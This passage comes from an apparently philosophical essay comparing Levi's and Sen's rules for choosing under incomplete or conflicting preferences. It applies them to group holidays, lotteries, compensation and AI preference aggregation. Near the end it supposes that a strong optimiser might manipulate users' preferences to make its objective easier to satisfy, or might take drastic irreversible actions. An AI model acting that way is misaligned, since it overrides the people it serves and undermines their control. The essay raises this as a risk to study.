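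Now suppose that one woman is travelling alone, and that U1 and U2 are two ways she may value the trips. The total no longer has a meaning, because there is no reason to count U1 twice. Every trip is undominated, meaning that no other trip beats it under both U1 and U2. This includes Portugal, which is not the best trip under either but ranks above South Africa under U1 and above Australia under U2.

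Mixing the two doesn't help. If she gives U1 a weight of w and U2 the remaining 1 − w, the trips score

Australia: w

Portugal: 0.4

South Africa: 1 − w

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so nobody who held either view, or any blend of them, would put Portugal first, even though it is a compromise between the two.

#### Levi's rule and Sen's rule

Philosophers disagree about whether she may choose Portugal. Levi's rule permits an option only if it is best under at least one permissible way of evaluating the options, which excludes Portugal. Amartya Sen's rule, called maximality, permits any option that no other option beats under every permissible way of evaluating them, so she may choose Portugal under his rule.

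Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, discusses a choice with this structure. Two allies, Tony and George, must agree on what to do in the Iraq War. George wants to stay the course and Tony wants to "cut and run". Both rank a phased withdrawal between these options, but closer to their worst option than to their best. Levi calls it "second worst" and concludes that they are not permitted to choose it. If it were at least halfway up both scales, he would call it "second best" and permit it, because some blend of their views would rank it first.

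Levi's result therefore depends on the numbers as well as the orderings. If Portugal were worth 0.6 under both U1 and U2, equal weights would give it 0.6 against 0.5 for each rival, and Levi would permit it. The orderings would still be x > m > y and y > m > x, so a system that stored only the orderings could not distinguish a second-worst option from a second-best one. The result also depends on Levi's assumption that every blend of two permissible views is itself permissible. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish accept his basic rule but don't always require the blends to be permissible.

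Comparisons of pairs can also mislead, so an AI developer can't apply Levi's rule using only a record of which pairs a person finds on a par. If the woman could choose only between Portugal and Australia, the rule would permit Portugal because U2 ranks it first. If she could choose only between Portugal and South Africa, the rule would permit Portugal because U1 ranks it first. Portugal becomes impermissible only when all three trips are available. Levi accepts that this conflicts with conditions economists often impose on consistent choice.

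Rabinowicz makes a similar distinction without using numbers. He calls an option "strongly maximal" if some permissible ordering ranks no option above it, and he gives an example of an option that Sen's rule permits even though every permissible ordering ranks some other option above it. He doubts whether choosing such an option could be justified, but leaves open what the right standard for choice is.

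The defence of Sen's rule is that there is no trip the woman ought to prefer to Portugal. She can use U2 to justify choosing Portugal over Australia, and U1 to justify choosing it over South Africa. But she has to change her view between the two justifications, because any single view she could adopt would lead her to choose a different trip.

The coin toss gives her an expected utility of 0.5 under both U1 and U2, against 0.4 for Portugal. It therefore ranks above Portugal on every permissible ordering, so Sen's rule also excludes Portugal once the toss is available. More generally, if the list of options is finite and lotteries are valued by expected utility, any option that no blend of views ranks first is worse, on every view, than some lottery over the others. The two rules therefore differ mainly when she can't use a lottery or when her preferences can't be represented by numbers.

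Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, raises another objection to Sen's rule using Sophie's Choice, in which a Nazi guard makes a mother decide which of her two children will live. If she can't rank either outcome above the other, Sen's rule permits both, so she has a rationally justified choice. Jitendranath finds this counterintuitive because he thinks no option is rationally justified in a hard choice. But permitting Sophie to save either child doesn't make the choice easy. Jitendranath sets Levi's rule aside because it requires more mathematical structure, but it would also permit both outcomes if each were best on some permissible ordering. The example therefore gives little reason to prefer one rule to the other.

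#### Levi's rule applied to people

Although Tony and George are two people, Levi treats their dispute as a single permissible set because it is more like one person's doubts than a clash of interests. They agree about what they want and differ only about the chances of getting it. Each puts aside his own opinion for the sake of argument, so that they can inquire together or act before they have finished inquiring.

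The siblings do have a clash of interests, and the case against Portugal is weaker for them. Portugal is nobody's favourite, but it spares the brother a holiday worth nothing to him. A rule that excluded Portugal because it isn't the best option from any single point of view would exclude a compromise that both sides might sensibly accept.

The difference grows when people disagree about facts as well as values. If Tony and George differ about both, Levi recognises four points of view, pairing each man's probabilities with each man's values. The siblings considering a tour, with a safari on dry days and a museum visit on wet ones, both valued it at 0.91 and a raffle at 0.84. But combining the brother's belief that rain is 90% likely with his sister's low opinion of the museum gives the tour a value of only 0.19. The raffle is best from that point of view, so Levi's rule permits it, although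 both siblings prefer the tour.

This may be right for one woman. If either belief and either value is permissible for her, it is natural to think she may combine them. But neither sibling holds the combined view, so an AI system that chose the raffle for them would be acting on an opinion it had assembled from parts of their views, against the wishes of both.

### Lotteries and compensation

A coin toss can serve fairness between people in a way that it cannot within one person. The economist Peter Diamond made this point against Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose two people want a single good equally. Giving it to the first for certain yields the same total expected utility as tossing a coin, so Harsanyi's theory ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a chance.

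The philosopher John Broome's 1990 essay *Fairness* explains why giving people equal chances can be fair. Broome argues that some reasons for giving a person a good are claims, which are duties owed to that person, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to a good that can't be divided, giving it to one of them leaves the other's claim completely unsatisfied. An equal chance of getting the good satisfies both claims to some extent.

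On this account, the siblings have a reason to use a lottery that the lone traveller lacks. She may still toss a coin, but she treats nobody unfairly if she books Australia without one. Sophie's case is more like that of the mother with one house to leave. Each child has a claim, so the argument for a lottery at least makes sense there.

Even the siblings could disagree about which lottery is fair. A fair coin gives each of them the same expected value, 0.5. Drawing one sibling's name and going wherever that person prefers gives each an equal chance to decide, but it makes Australia two-thirds likely, so each sister expects 0.67 and the brother 0.33. The lone traveller has no reason to prefer two-to-one odds over any others, because those odds come from counting people and there is only one.

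Compensation may do better than either lottery. Suppose $100 is worth 0.1 to each sibling. If they go to Australia and each sister pays their brother $250, the sisters end up with 0.75 each and he ends up with 0.5. He does as well as he could expect from the fair coin, without the risk, and the sisters do better. The traveller can't do the same, because moving $250 from one of her accounts to another doesn't make up for the safari she missed.

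It is also unclear whether Ben should be compensated, since he picked the steakhouse but could reasonably have preferred Ana's restaurant. He has lost something if he wanted steak, but nothing if he picked at random. His permissible set doesn't show which is true, so Ana would have to ask him. The fact that he could have preferred her restaurant is a reason to choose it, but doesn't prove that he gave up nothing.

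### Choosing more than once

Suppose the siblings take a joint holiday every year for ten years. If they vote each time, Australia always wins by two to one, so the sisters get 1 every year and the brother gets 0. Each vote may look fair by itself, but he gets nothing in all ten years. Alternating between the two continents would give all three an average of 0.5.

A lone traveller may go to Australia ten times, or alternate. If she can foresee all ten years, she shouldn't choose Portugal every time, because that averages 0.4 under both U1 and U2, while alternating averages 0.5. So a series of choices can exclude the second-worst option, as a coin flip can, even for someone who never gambles.

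In a group, the trades that cost a traveller $100 also need not involve the kind of error a lone traveller would make. Suppose a brother and sister take turns managing a booking, starting with Australia and the bonus. The brother swaps it for South Africa, which he prefers. His sister then swaps South Africa for Australia without the bonus, which she prefers. Each has followed his or her own ranking, yet both prefer the original booking to the final one.

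The remedies differ as well. The lone traveller can avoid the loss by remembering what she has already turned down, as Petersen's rule requires. The siblings need an agreement, because the brother's memory will not stop his sister from making the second swap. An AI agent that takes instructions from several people in turn could cause the same loss while following every instruction correctly. To prevent this, it would have to check each new instruction against the options that the group as a whole has given up, and warn the group of any conflict before acting.

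### Who may settle the matter

In the two-level model, the decision about which ordering in K_i to act on belongs to person i, while the decision about how to combine different people's orderings belongs to all of them, or to a procedure they have reason to accept. A developer may be entitled to make neither decision. Choosing u_Ben from Ben's set makes a decision that belonged to Ben, and setting his weight at 2 makes one that belonged to him and Ana together.

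An AI system can sometimes choose without asking. If Ben has told the app to book whatever suits the group, he has allowed it to use his flexibility, so it can choose x without asking him again. If the lone traveller's assistant has to book before it can reach her, it can choose Australia or South Africa without going against any preference she was required to have. It should then tell her that it made the choice, so that she doesn't mistake the booking for advice that the country it chose is better.

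The siblings' assistant has less freedom, because it has no authority to choose between them. If it can't reach them, it should look for a rule they have already accepted, or make a booking they can cancel. A random choice could be a good interim measure because it favours nobody, but the siblings may still want to replace it with something they agree on.

### What a strong optimiser would do

Small errors in an objective matter more when a system can search a huge range of options and bring about the one with the highest score. Suppose the search finds option w, which is to sell the family home and move to Australia permanently. This option scores 5 under U1 and −7 under U2.

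A system that maximises the total for the sisters and brother chooses w, which scores 5 + 5 − 7 = 3, over the holiday in Australia, which scores 2. The brother then has a ruined life instead of a disappointing trip. A wider search gives the system more chances to find options that benefit a majority while harming a minority, so limits on what it may do to any one person, such as a guaranteed minimum, become more important.

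Maximin would reject w, but a system that strongly optimises for it will sacrifice any amount of other people's benefit for even a tiny gain to the worst-off person. If the group that MaxMin-RLHF protects consists of annotators who misread their instructions, strong optimisation will make their mistake far more harmful.

For the lone traveller, w is best under U1, so both Levi's rule and Sen's permit it. She may be entitled to make the bold choice to emigrate, but that doesn't entitle a machine to make it for her. A machine that chose w would commit her to one of her permissible views, with a result that is terrible under another and very hard to undo. It would be wiser to limit the machine to options that she could reverse, or that are tolerable under every ordering in her set, because she hasn't yet decided between U1 and U2 and should remain able to. This reason doesn't depend on U2 having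 a claim.

Wang's proposal, that an agent act only when all its scoring models agree, gives some protection against w under either reading. Its drawback depends on the starting point. If the siblings have already moved to Australia, moving back would be worse under U1, so the agent would do nothing and the brother would be stuck with −7. The sisters would in effect have a veto, like Pini and colleagues' weak dictators. If the lone traveller had chosen to move and all her permissible views remained the same, the agent would also do nothing, but nobody would be stuck because of someone else's preference.

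A strong optimiser might also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. A system that earned credit for choosing what everyone may prefer could make its task easier by persuading people to accept more. Ana, for example, might come to think that eating steak was not a mistake. With a lone traveller, the system could nudge her towards whichever permissible view was easiest to satisfy. Her preferences would all be reasonable for her, so a check for mistakes would find nothing wrong, even though the system had made her choice. A developer would have to describe people's preferences accurately and also keep the system from earning credit by influencing people.

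### The cost of telling them apart

A practical developer could accept all this and still object that it takes too much effort. Nobody can list every ordering that millions of users could reasonably hold. The best ways of asking require repeated questions, the option to abstain, and a follow-up about whether the opposite answer would have been a mistake. People may also answer badly or exaggerate how firm they are. A single pooled reward model takes little effort to build and often works well.

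The objection is strong against any plan to measure every K_i in full, but developers need the distinction only where it would change what the system does. If one option ranks above another in all of everyone's permissible orderings, the system should prefer it under both readings. If an assistant can give different users different answers, as it can with reply length, it can often follow each user's latest request without finding out whether the user could have wanted something else.

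Some of the most useful information is cheap to collect. A developer can give each annotator an anonymous code to keep that person's answers together, and can record in the dataset when a conflict comes from two sets of instructions or from weights that a designer chose. The developer can also ask follow-up questions about only a sample of the comparisons. Suppose a project collects 10,000 comparisons, and 3,000 of them concern pairs on which people split. Asking the follow-up about a random tenth of those 3,000 would add 300 questions, or 3% to the total. If the answers were independent, they would estimate the share of people who would accept the opposite choice to within about six percentage points. This would show whether firm disagreement or flexibility was more common, and so whether a closer look was worth the money, though it wouldn't show what any particular person would accept.

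When nobody has the time or money to investigate a conflict, a developer can ask which mistake would be worse. Treating Ben's flexibility as a firm preference may lead to an unnecessary coin toss or compromise. Treating the siblings' dispute as parity may let a machine override the brother without detecting that he had anything at stake. It is therefore usually safer to assume that people disagree when a choice affects several of them, and to leave the choice to the person affected when there is only one.

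Both assumptions carry risk. Ana suffers if the app treats Ben's casual pick as a firm preference, and a lone traveller may have wanted a recommendation. But a developer needs very little data to know how many people a choice affects, and can use that information even without knowing the permissible sets.
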